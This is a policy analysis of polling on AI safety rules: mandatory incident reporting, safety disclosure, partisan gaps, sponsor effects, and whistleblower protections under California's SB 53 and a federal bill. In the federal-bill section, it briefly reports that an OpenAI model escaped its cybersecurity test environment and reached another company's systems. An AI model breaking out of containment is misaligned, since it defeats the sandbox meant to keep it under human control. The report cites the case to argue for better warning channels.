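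The two reporting questions differed in more than their deadlines, so the 11-point gap in strong support does not show that voters want a shorter deadline. The 24-hour question mentioned people who "could soon be killed or seriously hurt", while the 15-day question mentioned only "serious AI safety problems". The 15-day question also named the Attorney General as the recipient, while the 24-hour question named no recipient. To measure the effect of the deadline, a pollster would have to give everyone the same incident and recipient and vary only the number of days.

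### Why the parts outscore the package

The package had 75% support, less than any single duty, although voters supported its parts separately. The penalties in the package could explain this. If people support a package only when they support everything in it, its support cannot exceed that of its least popular part, and fines had 77% support. Answers to the questions about fines and the package were also similar overall, with 12% unsure about each.

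However, the question about New York and California is hard to reconcile with that explanation. It described rules requiring companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but did not mention penalties. This combination had 79% support, while the closest single duties each had 86%. For everyone's answers to be consistent, 7% of voters would have to want companies to explain how they handle risks but not report problems, and another 7% would have to want the reverse. That is possible but seems unlikely, because the duties are so similar. The mention of other states may also have reassured some voters, and without it support might have been even lower.

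The format of the questions probably explains some of the difference in support between the package and the single duties. The package question began "Based on what you know", which made it easy for people to say they did not know, and few had heard much about the legislation. The questions about single duties were short and concrete, and came after two questions that explained the rules' purpose. On average, 86% of voters supported a single duty, 7% opposed it and 7% were unsure. About half of the extra support compared with the package corresponds to fewer opponents and half to fewer undecided voters.

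Acquiescence may have added to this. Someone who has just agreed that companies should report dangers may be more inclined to agree that they should also check for them, and a tired respondent may give the same answer to every item on a list. MassINC rotated the order of the duties so that no single duty would benefit from its position, but rotation does not prevent acquiescence from raising support for all of them.

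Voters did not agree with everything, though. At least 14% supported 24-hour reporting but not fines (91 − 77). Later in the MassINC poll, only 50% supported and 31% opposed another part of the proposed law, a fund for AI companies and research in Massachusetts. Californians in the Carnegie survey were similarly lukewarm about a public computing cluster. But both proposals would probably cost the state money, while the nine duties appear to cost only the companies. Voters could be selective about public spending and still agree rather automatically to demands on large businesses.

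Legislators usually vote on a bill as a whole, so the 75% and 79% figures are a better guide to support for a law than the figures of 85% or more for its parts. The separate questions are more useful for comparing duties.

### Differences between the parties

Koczela's slides show support by party only as an average across all nine duties. On average, 75% of Democrats strongly supported each duty, compared with 71% of independents and others and 56% of Republicans. Weighted by each group's share of the sample, these figures come within a point of the 68% average for all voters. The party figures in Beacon's New York poll are not consistent with its overall result in this way.

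The partisan gap in strong support is 19 points. With about 390 Republicans and 700 Democrats in the sample, the gap's margin of error is roughly 8 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. It is the widest gap in the slides. Average strong support ranged only from 63% to 73% across groups defined by sex, age, race and income.

Worry about AI does not fully explain these patterns. Republicans were less likely than Democrats to say they were more concerned than excited about AI (57% against 70%), which fits their weaker support. But voters in households with incomes below $50,000 were the most concerned of any group, at 74%, and their strong support for the duties averaged only 63%. Voters in households with incomes above $250,000 were less concerned, at 51%, but their strong support averaged 70%.

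The overall totals also imply a minimum level of Republican support for each duty. About 10% of all voters did not support 24-hour reporting. Even if all of them were Republicans, they would be only about a third of the state's Republicans (10 / 31), so at least two-thirds of Republicans must have supported it. The same calculation gives a minimum of 61% for whistleblower protection and 55% for reporting to the Attorney General within 15 days.

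For fines, the minimum is 26%, so it is unclear whether most Republicans were in favour. On the average duty, strong support was 12 points lower among Republicans than among all voters. If the gap was the same for fines, roughly 44% of Republicans strongly supported them. Koczela reports that majorities of every group "strongly support" the proposed rules, but this describes the average and may not be true of each duty.

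### Who should enforce the rules, and is the risk worth more than the delay?

When MassINC asked voters who should be mainly responsible for enforcing any new rules, 39% chose a separate state agency or commission, 33% the Attorney General and 13% the AI companies. In total, 72% chose one of the two public bodies. The Senate bill would let the Attorney General sue developers. Voters who prefer a separate agency may not object to that, since 86% of voters were content for companies to report serious problems to the Attorney General.

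Many voters who disliked government interference in general still accepted a reporting duty. In MassINC's forced choice, 23% preferred to leave safety to the companies. When asked about 24-hour reporting, 91% supported it, so at least 14% of voters (23 + 91 − 100) held both views. That is at least three-fifths of the 23%. They may not see a duty to report danger as interference, or they may have given little thought to one of the questions.

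MassINC also asked voters which of two problems concerned them more. Seventy-eight percent chose the risk that AI could cause serious harm without regulations and safety rules, and 11% chose the risk that rules could slow useful innovation. The question did not measure how much innovation voters would give up. In the earlier question, 59% chose government oversight, so at least 19% of voters were more concerned about unregulated AI but did not choose oversight.

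National results are similar. In the Fox News poll of May 2026, 80% of registered voters thought regulation should prioritize protecting the public, and 19% thought it should prioritize promoting innovation. Democrats (83%) and Republicans (77%) differed by only six points in their support for protection.

In Massachusetts, 70% of voters wanted the state to take a leading role rather than wait for other states, and 66% wanted it to lead rather than wait for the federal government. Of the 21% who preferred to wait for the federal government, 43% said Massachusetts should pass its own rules if the federal government did not act. Together, these groups bring the share who would accept state rules, either now or later, to about 75%.

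### Single duties in other polls

The closest comparison on disclosure is Verasight's poll of 1,690 American adults on 18 and 19 June 2026, in which 89% supported requiring companies to publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems. Verasight reports no "don't know" answers, which makes its total look higher than the Massachusetts poll's. Among Massachusetts voters who gave an opinion, 91% supported making companies explain publicly how they handle major risks (86% of all respondents, out of the 94% with an opinion), so the two polls agree closely.

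The two polls differ more on strong support, which was 55% in the Verasight poll and 66% in Massachusetts. One likely reason is that Verasight labelled its milder positive answer "support", while MassINC labelled it "somewhat support". People who moderately favour a rule may be content with "support" but find "somewhat support" too weak, and so choose the stronger answer.

MassINC's Massachusetts list included two questions about safety checks, but neither mentioned anyone outside the company. Verasight did ask about independent review of the most powerful systems before companies deploy them, and 89% supported it, the same share as for publishing test results. Voters thus seem as willing to require outside review as disclosure, at least when nobody mentions the cost.

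Support is lower in polls that present objections. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a University of Maryland survey of 1,202 adults, who received a briefing and arguments from both sides before giving their views. One proposal would make companies tell the government, on request, how they had trained AI systems that make decisions in areas such as hiring and healthcare. A majority found it convincing that this would be government overreach and violate companies' privacy, but 74% still supported the proposal.

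The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports a national poll of 1,007 likely voters that included an argument for and against each proposal. In the poll, 70% supported requiring developers of powerful models to have strong cybersecurity protections, and 69% supported a federal whistleblower bill. By comparison, support for whistleblower protection in Massachusetts was 88%.

Support can be lower when a question includes objections or when the duty itself is heavier. *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), a poll of 2,000 adults for the advocacy group Demand Progress, asked simply whether companies should have to prove their systems safe before releasing them, and 76% said yes. This duty is much heavier than disclosure because a company that could not prove its system safe could not release it.

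| Poll | Single duty | Support | Arguments on both sides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MassINC, Massachusetts voters | Publicly explain how major risks are handled | 86% | No |
| Verasight, US adults | Publish safety-test results | 89% | No |
| Demand Progress, US adults | Prove systems safe before release | 76% | No |
| Program for Public Consultation, US adults | Tell government about training on request | 74% | Yes |
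| AI Policy Institute, US likely voters | Protect powerful models against cyberattack | 70% | Yes |

In the national Maryland survey, 77% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats supported the duty to tell government about training. In the AI Policy Institute's national poll, support for the cybersecurity duty was six points higher among Republicans than among Democrats. Those figures measure total support, whereas the 19-point partisan gap in Massachusetts is in strong support. Republicans and Democrats in Massachusetts may therefore differ more in how strongly they favour these duties than in whether they favour them.

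## What do national polls show about mandatory reporting and disclosure?

Nearly nine in ten American adults think AI companies should have to publish their safety test results, and Republicans are about as likely as Democrats to think so. This finding comes from a single poll, because national pollsters have seldom asked about individual transparency measures. They have more often asked whether government should regulate AI more, or whether companies should have to test their models. Large majorities say yes to those questions too, but a person can want more regulation without wanting disclosure.

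### Questions about disclosure

In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), respondents said how far they supported or opposed three "AI regulations", one of which would make companies "publicly disclose the results of safety testing for their most powerful AI systems". Support for this requirement was 89% overall, with 90% among Democrats and 88% among Republicans, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026). If each party made up about a third of the 1,690 respondents, the two-point gap has a margin of error of more than four points, so support may not differ between the parties.

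Verasight asked respondents about publishing test results but not about publishing safety plans. The nearest equivalent to publishing test results in the three state laws is the summary of risk assessments in a large developer's transparency report, so respondents supported something a little stronger than that part of the laws.

The 89% is probably somewhat too high because Verasight's poll had no "don't know" option. In Massachusetts, 6% of voters were unsure about making companies explain how they handle major risks. In the AI Policy Institute's national poll of June 2026, between 15% and 19% were unsure about each proposal that they could support or oppose. If between 6% and 19% of Verasight's respondents had been unsure, as in these other polls, and the rest had split as before, support would have been between 72% and 84%, still a large majority.

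Opposition to disclosure was higher among people under 30 (17%) than among those aged 65 and over (4%). This may be because younger people worry less about extreme risks. Only 34% of under-30s were very concerned about AI systems that humans can no longer control or shut down, compared with 56% of the oldest group. Greater trust in the industry seems a less likely explanation, since 53% of under-30s thought that AI companies' own regulatory proposals were designed mainly to benefit the companies, compared with 39% of the oldest group.

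Verasight ran the survey during a public dispute between Anthropic and the federal government over the safety of a new model. The dispute probably did not affect the result much, because Verasight asked about disclosure before mentioning the dispute, and 56% of respondents later said they did not know enough about the dispute to have an opinion.

In the University of Maryland's 2025 survey, 74% of respondents supported a different kind of disclosure, in which companies would have to tell the government, on request, how they had trained decision-making AI. The information would not necessarily be made public, and the rule would cover many ordinary systems that the frontier laws do not. Support was almost equal among Republicans and Democrats, and the Program for Public Consultation found that it varied little by place, from 70% in the most Republican states to 77% in the most Democratic ones.

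The Program had asked the same question in March 2024, when total support was 72%, with 81% of Democrats and 67% of Republicans in favor. The partisan gap had closed by 2025, though total support had hardly changed. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two surveys, and people may be more willing to have companies give information to a government run by their own party. If so, the change of president may partly explain the close agreement in 2025. This effect should be weaker for laws that send information to the public rather than to officials.

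Total support in 2025 was lower than support among Republicans (77%) or Democrats (76%), so support was lower among people outside the two parties. If those people made up a fifth of the sample, about 64% of them were in favour. The rest may have been unsure rather than opposed. When the AI Policy Institute asked likely voters to choose between mandatory safety standards and no regulation, 18% of independents were unsure, compared with 14% of Republicans and 11% of Democrats. Independents were no more likely than Republicans or Democrats to choose no regulation.

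### The lack of national evidence on incident reporting

Neither Verasight nor the Maryland researchers asked whether companies should have to report safety failures to government. The AI Policy Institute's June report charts support for 15 measures, from an "off switch" for powerful systems to shared standards with allied countries, but they do not include incident reporting or safety disclosure.

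The closest measure on that list is mandatory safety testing before release, which 71% of likely voters supported and 13% opposed, with 72% support in each party. Gallup, in research with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a technology and national security think tank, also found majorities in favor of independent expert testing in 2025. These results are only indirect evidence of support for mandatory reporting, because a company could test a model thoroughly before release and still not report an accident a year later.

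AI Policy Institute's *Generic Toplines* (2026) reports an earlier poll, from January 2026, in which 76% of 2,830 likely voters supported a bill requiring safety tests. The result is easy to mistake for a national one because the document does not state where those voters lived. The press release, AI Policy Institute's *New Polling*, describes the survey as a poll of House districts and presents the results as the views of "battleground" voters, who are not a sample of the country.

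The Massachusetts poll is therefore still the best evidence on incident reporting, and the obvious objection to using it nationally is that the state has so many Democrats. A rough correction is to take each party group's average strong support for the nine duties and weight it by the group's national share. In the AI Policy Institute's national sample, counting people who lean towards a party, about 44% were Democrats, 44% Republicans and 12% neither. With those shares, average strong support becomes

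0.44 × 75 + 0.44 × 56 + 0.12 × 71 ≈ 66%.

The Massachusetts average was 68%, so the state's party balance makes little difference. The calculation assumes that Massachusetts Republicans share the views of Republicans elsewhere, which they may not. It also covers all nine duties, not just the two on reporting.

### Is government doing enough?

National evidence on the general demand for regulation is much better. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania interviewed 1,320 adults from a probability-based panel between 16 June and 19 July 2026. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 22% said about the right amount and 8% said too much. Eighty percent of Democrats said too little, compared with 61% of independents and 58% of Republicans.

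The figure had been 65% in the Center's previous survey, in February and March. Before rounding, the rise was 2.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.1 to +7.2, so opinion may not have changed. A more precise comparison uses only the 1,241 people who answered both surveys. Among them the rise was 3.4 points, and the interval, from −0.3 to +7.1, still includes zero. Over the same months, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%, so the panel could detect a large shift in opinion, but there was no large shift on regulation.

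Pollsters rarely repeat questions like this. Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, reviewed years of surveys and criticized the lack of data tracking opinion over time. They also cite a British survey from September 2023 in which 60% thought their government was doing too little to regulate AI and 3% too much. Concern about weak regulation therefore dates back to at least 2023 and extends beyond the United States, although the British question was not about disclosure or reporting either.

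AI safety was much more prominent in the news by the autumn of 2026, when Reuters and Ipsos polled registered voters. The six-day poll ended on 5 October, just after the White House had announced a voluntary safety agreement with leading AI companies. International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026) reports that 57% thought the Trump administration had not taken AI risks seriously enough or at all, and 54% thought the same of Congress. It also reports that 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter regulation. A Taiwanese report on the poll, 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), adds that a third of Republicans shared the criticism of the administration, and that 62% of voters feared AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future.

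An Associated Press-NORC poll published the same week had similar results. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while about half said this of promoting technological innovation.

The partisan gap varies widely between these polls and the ones on disclosure. The table also includes a large survey that Anthropic (2026) commissioned and a Vanderbilt University poll described in Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026).

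| Poll | What respondents supported or thought | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, June 2026 | Companies should publish safety-test results | 90% | 88% | 2 |
| Program for Public Consultation, July–August 2025 | Companies should tell government about training on request | 76% | 77% | −1 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | 22 |
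| Reuters/Ipsos, in International Business Times, October 2026 | Government should regulate AI more strictly | 80% | 61% | 19 |
| Anthropic, November–December 2025 | Government should be involved in developing and regulating AI | 79% | 68% | 11 |
| Vanderbilt, in Axios, published March 2026 | Favour regulating AI | 56% | 61% | −5 |

The gap is widest in the Annenberg and Reuters/Ipsos polls, where the wording encourages people to judge what government has done so far. Republicans control the White House and Congress, so a Republican who answers "too little" is criticising their own side. But only 9% of Republicans in the Annenberg survey said there was too much regulation, about the same as among Democrats. Most of the Republicans who did not say "too little" said "about the right amount", and they could still support a disclosure rule. If the Verasight and Annenberg results both describe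 Republicans accurately, at least 30% of them (88 − 58) favour publishing test results but do not think government has done too little.

The Vanderbilt result does not fit this pattern neatly, since its general question produced lower support and a small gap in the other direction. Two polls on "regulating AI" can differ by twenty points or more among Democrats alone. When a question mentions only "regulation", respondents have to imagine the rule for themselves.

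People who want government involved in AI may not be thinking mainly of frontier models. YouGov surveyed 51,993 people aged 16 and over for Anthropic, and 71% wanted government involved. They most wanted action on privacy (56%), child safety (52%) and liability for harm (49%). Asked to pick the three steps most likely to make AI benefit humanity, 47% chose holding companies legally liable and 29% chose independent watchdogs with real power. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not deal with privacy or child safety, so citing the 71% as support for those laws overstates the evidence.

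### Do campaign-funded polls find more support?

Three comparisons suggest that polls paid for by campaigners show no more support than polls by universities and news organisations on similar questions. If sponsors were inflating the results, the campaigners' polls should show more support.

A new organisation launched by Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, commissioned a poll of 1,502 registered voters in September 2026. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026), published by the news site Semafor, reports that half of them thought AI was moving too fast. In the Associated Press-NORC poll a few weeks later, 64% of adults thought so. The campaigner's poll produced the lower figure, though the populations differ and the questions may too.

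Most respondents also favor safety when polls set it against innovation. Quinnipiac University surveyed 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September 2026, and 81% said safety should come first, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). In the Fox News poll of May 2026, 80% put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. The majority was smaller in a June poll by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation: 69% wanted the federal government to focus on reviewing AI for safety, 19% wanted it to focus on helping companies develop AI quickly, and 12% were unsure. Excluding those who were unsure, 78% (69 / 88) chose safety reviews, which is close to the other two results.

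Three polls found that most Republicans support mandatory AI testing or review. The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026) reports a May 2026 poll by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in which 71% of Republican voters preferred mandatory testing, 17% preferred voluntary testing and 12% preferred none. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 62% of Republicans, or 72% of those with an opinion, preferred required government review to voluntary review. Support was highest in the University of Maryland survey, where 84% of Republicans, after hearing arguments on both sides, wanted AI systems that make important decisions about people to pass a government test before use. Those systems are different from frontier models, but the result gives no sign that the advocacy groups exaggerated.

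The results of Anthropic's company-funded survey also look similar to those of independent polling. It found 71% support for government involvement, while *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (Ipsos, 2025) reports that 68% of respondents to an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll said government should regulate AI to ensure public safety.

Question format seems to affect results more than who paid for the poll. Verasight's poll had no client, yet it found 89% support, the highest for any specific rule in these national polls, probably because respondents heard no objections and had no "unsure" option.

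Sponsors can still influence the overall evidence by choosing which subjects to poll. The AI Policy Institute and Americans for Responsible Innovation asked mostly about testing and review, which are stronger measures than disclosure. They may regard disclosure as too modest to need a poll, which would help explain why there is so little national evidence on it. Sponsors can also influence answers through wording. Gold writes that voters in both parties wanted the American public, and not Silicon Valley billionaires, to decide the future of AI. If the question asked people to choose between the public and billionaires, agreement across party lines is not surprising.

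In Bores's poll, AI came last on a list of 13 issues that voters said they cared about. But when Fox News asked registered voters about AI regulation on its own, 40% called it extremely urgent for the federal government to address and 37% called it very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). People readily call a problem urgent when asked about it alone, even if they would rank many others above it.

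These campaign-funded polls all come from groups that want more regulation. The comparison therefore gives no obvious sign that supporters have inflated the figures, but it cannot show how much an opponent of disclosure could lower them by asking a different question.

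## How strong is support for protecting AI company whistleblowers?

In Carnegie's 2025 survey, 79% of Californians supported a state policy to protect technology workers who speak out when their employers use AI unlawfully, with similar support among Republicans and Democrats. The survey asked only about violations of the law, but AI employees have campaigned for new protections largely because many of the dangers that worry them are legal.

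### Why AI employees asked for protection

In May 2024, news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign broad agreements not to disclose information about the company or criticise it. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the company stake they had already earned. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) explains that the terms would have barred former employees from ever criticising OpenAI, even on the basis of publicly known facts. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI soon apologised and promised not to enforce the terms.

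A few weeks later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough because they focus on illegal activity, while "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated".

The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that no general federal statute protects whistleblowers in private companies, although some statutes cover particular industries, such as railways and food. Most frontier developers have their headquarters in California, where the general whistleblower law bars employers from punishing employees who report a violation of any law to the government or within the company, but does not protect employees who report a danger that breaks no law.

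Suppose safety tests show that a model can, with a little manipulation, give very effective help to someone making a biological weapon, and the company releases it anyway. Under the general law, a tester who warned the government would be protected only if the release was illegal. Trade-secret law has a similar gap. A 2016 federal statute gives immunity to people who reveal trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law.

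### What Carnegie found in California

Carnegie asked its question before legislators finalized the wording of SB 53's whistleblower clause. Klaus and colleagues report that 8% opposed a state policy to protect AI company whistleblowers, which leaves 13% who neither supported nor opposed it. The table shows how strongly people supported the policy, with the "somewhat" column calculated as total support minus strong support.

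| | Strongly support | Somewhat support | Total support |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 60% | 19% | 79% |
| Democrats | 71% | 15% | 86% |
| Republicans | 56% | 28% | 84% |

Democrats and Republicans differ by only 2 points in total support but by 15 points in strong support. A third of the Republicans who support the policy do so only somewhat, compared with about a sixth of the Democrats who support it. These mild supporters are probably more likely to change their minds if they hear about a drawback or an opposing argument. If half of them in each party stopped supporting the policy, support would fall to about 79% among Democrats and 70% among Republicans, and the gap would grow to 8 or 9 points.

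Republicans were also less enthusiastic than Democrats about another policy in the survey, protecting workers from losing their jobs to AI. Sixty percent of Democrats and 35% of Republicans strongly supported it. Unlike for whistleblower protections, total support also differed widely, at 79% among Democrats and 58% among Republicans. Republican support was 26 points higher for protecting whistleblowers than for protecting jobs, so it does not simply reflect sympathy for workers. The whistleblower question's focus on lawbreaking may have raised Republican support, since people who dislike regulation can still want companies to obey the law.

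Support was much higher among registered voters (83%) than among unregistered people (60%). These figures are consistent with the overall result if about 83% of respondents were registered. Many of the unregistered people who did not support the policy may have had no opinion, since people less interested in politics often have none.

Support among registered voters overall was lower than among either Democrats or Republicans, so it must have been lower still among independents and members of smaller parties. If these groups made up a quarter of registered voters, about 76% of them supported the policy.

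It is unclear how many people answered the question. The results chart lists a sample size of 557, about a third of the 1,601 people surveyed, but Carnegie does not mention in its methods that some questions went to only part of the sample. YouGov may have asked a random third of respondents this question, or the number on the chart may be a mistake.

The main finding holds with either sample size. Allowing for weighting, the 79% has a margin of error of just under 3 points with 1,601 respondents and just under 5 points with 557. The difference in strong support between the parties is less certain. If 45% of respondents were Democrats and 25% were Republicans, the 15-point gap has a margin of error of about 8 points with the full sample and about 14 points with the smaller one, so it would be barely statistically significant with the smaller sample.

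### What other polls have asked

The AI Policy Institute polled 1,000 California voters on 4 and 5 August 2024, when the state legislature was considering SB 1047, a safety-testing bill that Governor Newsom later vetoed. Voters chose between two versions of the bill's whistleblower protections. Sixty-nine percent preferred broad protections that covered contractors and any safety concern, while 17% preferred narrow protections that covered direct employees and violations of a company's safety plan.

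This question combined who should be protected with what they could report, so a voter who wanted to protect contractors, but only when they reported violations, had no suitable option. The Institute was campaigning for SB 1047 and against amendments that it attributed mainly to Anthropic, so it had an interest in showing that voters rejected the amendments.

However, the Institute says that respondents heard arguments from both sides, and they opposed some changes more than others. 55% thought that SB 1047 should not be made less strict, 14 points fewer than the share who preferred broad whistleblower protections. So some voters who were open to a weaker bill, or unsure about one, must have wanted its whistleblower protections to stay broad.

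The two polls from the summer of 2026 also found majorities in favour. Support was 88% in Massachusetts. In the AI Policy Institute's national poll, which gave arguments on both sides, 69% supported a federal whistleblower bill. Allowing for respondents who were unsure, between 12% and 16% must have opposed the bill, which is higher than the 8% in the Carnegie survey but still low.

Americans seem to favour whistleblower protection in other industries too. In a Marist poll that did not ask about AI, 81% of likely voters thought Congress should prioritise passing stronger laws to protect employees who report corporate fraud, and 86% supported stronger legal protections for federal whistleblowers. Whistleblower Network News, a specialist news outlet, commissioned the poll. The figures come from Smulison's *NWC Launches Congressional Survey on the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an article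 for the National Whistleblower Center, which helped to draft the federal AI bill. The article does not give the poll's date or sample size.

The Marist results suggest that much of the support for AI whistleblowers comes from a general belief that people who report wrongdoing should not suffer for it. That belief may be more stable than opinions about a new technology. But a respondent can support AI whistleblowers on that basis without having thought about what makes their situation unusual, such as the difficulty of reporting a danger that is still hypothetical.

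### What SB 53 protects

Carnegie did not ask about the main protection that SB 53 added to California law, which covers some reports of dangers that break no law. Before SB 53, the state already protected employees who reported unlawful uses of AI to the government or their managers.

SB 53 has two levels of protection, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. The general whistleblower law covers violations of all laws, so it protects any employee who reports a violation of SB 53. For example, an employee could tell the Attorney General that a company had hidden a critical safety incident or was ignoring its published safety plan. Outsiders would struggle to discover such violations, so whistleblower protection helps the state enforce the rules on incident reporting and safety disclosures.

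Employees who report dangers that break no law are protected only if they are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Institute for Law & AI notes that this wording could cover anyone who works on information security, or only the few people who deal with catastrophic risks, and that a court may have to decide.

The danger must also result from a catastrophic risk, so an employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company risks causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Taken literally, the law would not cover a risk of 49 deaths. It also would not cover the risk of a cyberattack that a person directs a model to carry out, however destructive, because it includes only cyberattacks that a model conducts without meaningful human oversight.

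The text of SB 53 published by FindLaw protects employees who report a danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, which by definition has not happened yet. A comparison table in the San Francisco Public Press' *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) makes the law look even narrower than it is by listing it as offering no protection before harm occurs. Most of the incidents that companies must report do require that someone has already been harmed, but the law defines those incidents separately.

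Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group that had supported an early draft of the law, told the San Francisco Public Press that a whistleblower would need a "crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause. This overstates the legal test, which requires reasonable cause rather than proof. Her practical point is stronger, because an engineer who finds a serious flaw in a model may not know whether it could kill five people or 500, and may decide it is safer to say nothing.

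### The removal of contractors

An early draft of SB 53 covered contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers as well as employees. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the removal of contractors among the changes that legislators made "to address opposition concerns". This matters because AI companies often use contractors to test models for dangerous abilities and look for ways around their safeguards, so contractors may see a problem before most employees do.

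Legislators broadened the bill in two ways. The early draft applied to risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 100 people, and the final law lowered this to more than 50. The final law also forbids contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports, while the early draft mentioned only rules, regulations and policies. This helps with agreements like OpenAI's, although the San Francisco Public Press points out that SB 53 doesn't address companies taking back equity.

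SB 53 falls between the two options in the AI Policy Institute's 2024 poll. Like the narrow option, it leaves out contractors. But it covers some dangers that don't violate a safety plan or a law, which the narrow option did not. The poll suggests that most California voters would have preferred broader protections, though nobody asked them about SB 53's terms.

Workers in New York and Illinois can report a wider range of dangers. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower clause, but the state's general whistleblower law protects people who reasonably believe they are reporting a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It covers contractors, and a serious danger to one person can qualify. Illinois has a similar law for employees in all industries, and its new AI law also has a whistleblower clause.

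### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill in Congress, would protect more people than SB 53 and cover less extreme dangers. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, and a bipartisan group of colleagues introduced it on 15 May 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (U.S. Congress, 2025). Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced a matching bill in the House.

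The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal law involving AI. It would also protect those who report security weaknesses that could let others steal a company's models, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths for such a danger. Workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and receive double their lost pay, and companies could not use contracts to remove these rights.

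Sayidali and colleagues give an example of why the lower threshold matters. During a cybersecurity evaluation, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. It is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned the government. For this kind of danger, SB 53 would have protected the employee only if they worked on such risks and had reason to expect mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. Under the federal bill, the employee would need to show only a reasonable belief that the company had failed to deal with a substantial and specific danger.

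Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the federal bill but object to its wording on failing to respond appropriately, because a company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response, however inadequate, and courts might take years to settle what counts as appropriate. The bill also leaves out violations of state law, so it would not cover a report that a company had broken SB 53's disclosure rules. It does not clearly cover staff at independent organisations that test a company's models without being its contractors.

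The table compares these protections with two of the poll questions.

| | Who has protection | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie question, 2025 | Whistleblowers at technology companies | Unlawful uses of AI | Not specified ("speak out") |
| AI Policy Institute's broad option, 2024 | Employees and contractors | Any concern about safety | Not specified |
| California's general law | Employees | Violations of any law | Government or managers |
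| SB 53's added protection | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Dangers from catastrophic risks; violations of SB 53 | Attorney General, federal authorities or managers |
| Federal bill | Current and former employees and contractors | Violations of federal law; substantial and specific dangers; security weaknesses | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress or managers |

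The last column shows the clearest mismatch. People who heard Carnegie's phrase "speak out" may well have imagined an employee talking to a journalist, but neither SB 53's added protection nor the federal bill covers disclosures to the media. An employee who wanted to warn the public directly, as Kokotajlo did, would get little protection from either. Gitau and colleagues recommend protecting public disclosure when other channels have failed or when a danger is serious and imminent. No published poll appears to have asked voters whether they support this.

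The bill's prospects are uncertain. Smulison describes it as stalled in committee. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. In August, Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment gave the proposal its best chance of reaching a vote. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a wider discussion draft, is another possible route because it includes a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers.

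### Objections and what voters have heard of them

AI companies' main concern has been their trade secrets. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored SB 53, told the San Francisco Public Press that companies had warned Senator Wiener's team about insiders revealing proprietary information. The Institute for Law & AI points out that if a law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a rival's secrets by hiring one of its employees. Publishing details of a model's dangerous abilities could also help criminals or hostile states reproduce them.

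The usual response is to protect only reports made to the government or within the company. The federal bill does this, and Bullock and Arnold consider it a sensible balance. But if managers and the government both ignore a worker's warning, the worker cannot safely take it further.

Another possible objection is that new laws duplicate existing ones. This has some force against the policy in Carnegie's question, since California already protected employees who reported unlawful uses of AI to the authorities. The objection is much weaker when a danger breaks no law, or when a contractor in California reports it. A specific law may also be useful where it overlaps with an old one, because employees are more likely to come forward if they are sure the law protects them.

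Companies also worry about unfounded complaints. Gandhi argued that if the protections covered too many people, more might use them unfairly, and that companies did not want whistleblowers to drag them into public or private disputes. Supporters reply that whistleblowers must have reasonable grounds for their belief. Bullock and Arnold add that the federal bill's "substantial and specific" test would probably exclude highly speculative fears. The test protects companies from weak complaints, but it may also exclude some early warnings about poorly understood risks.

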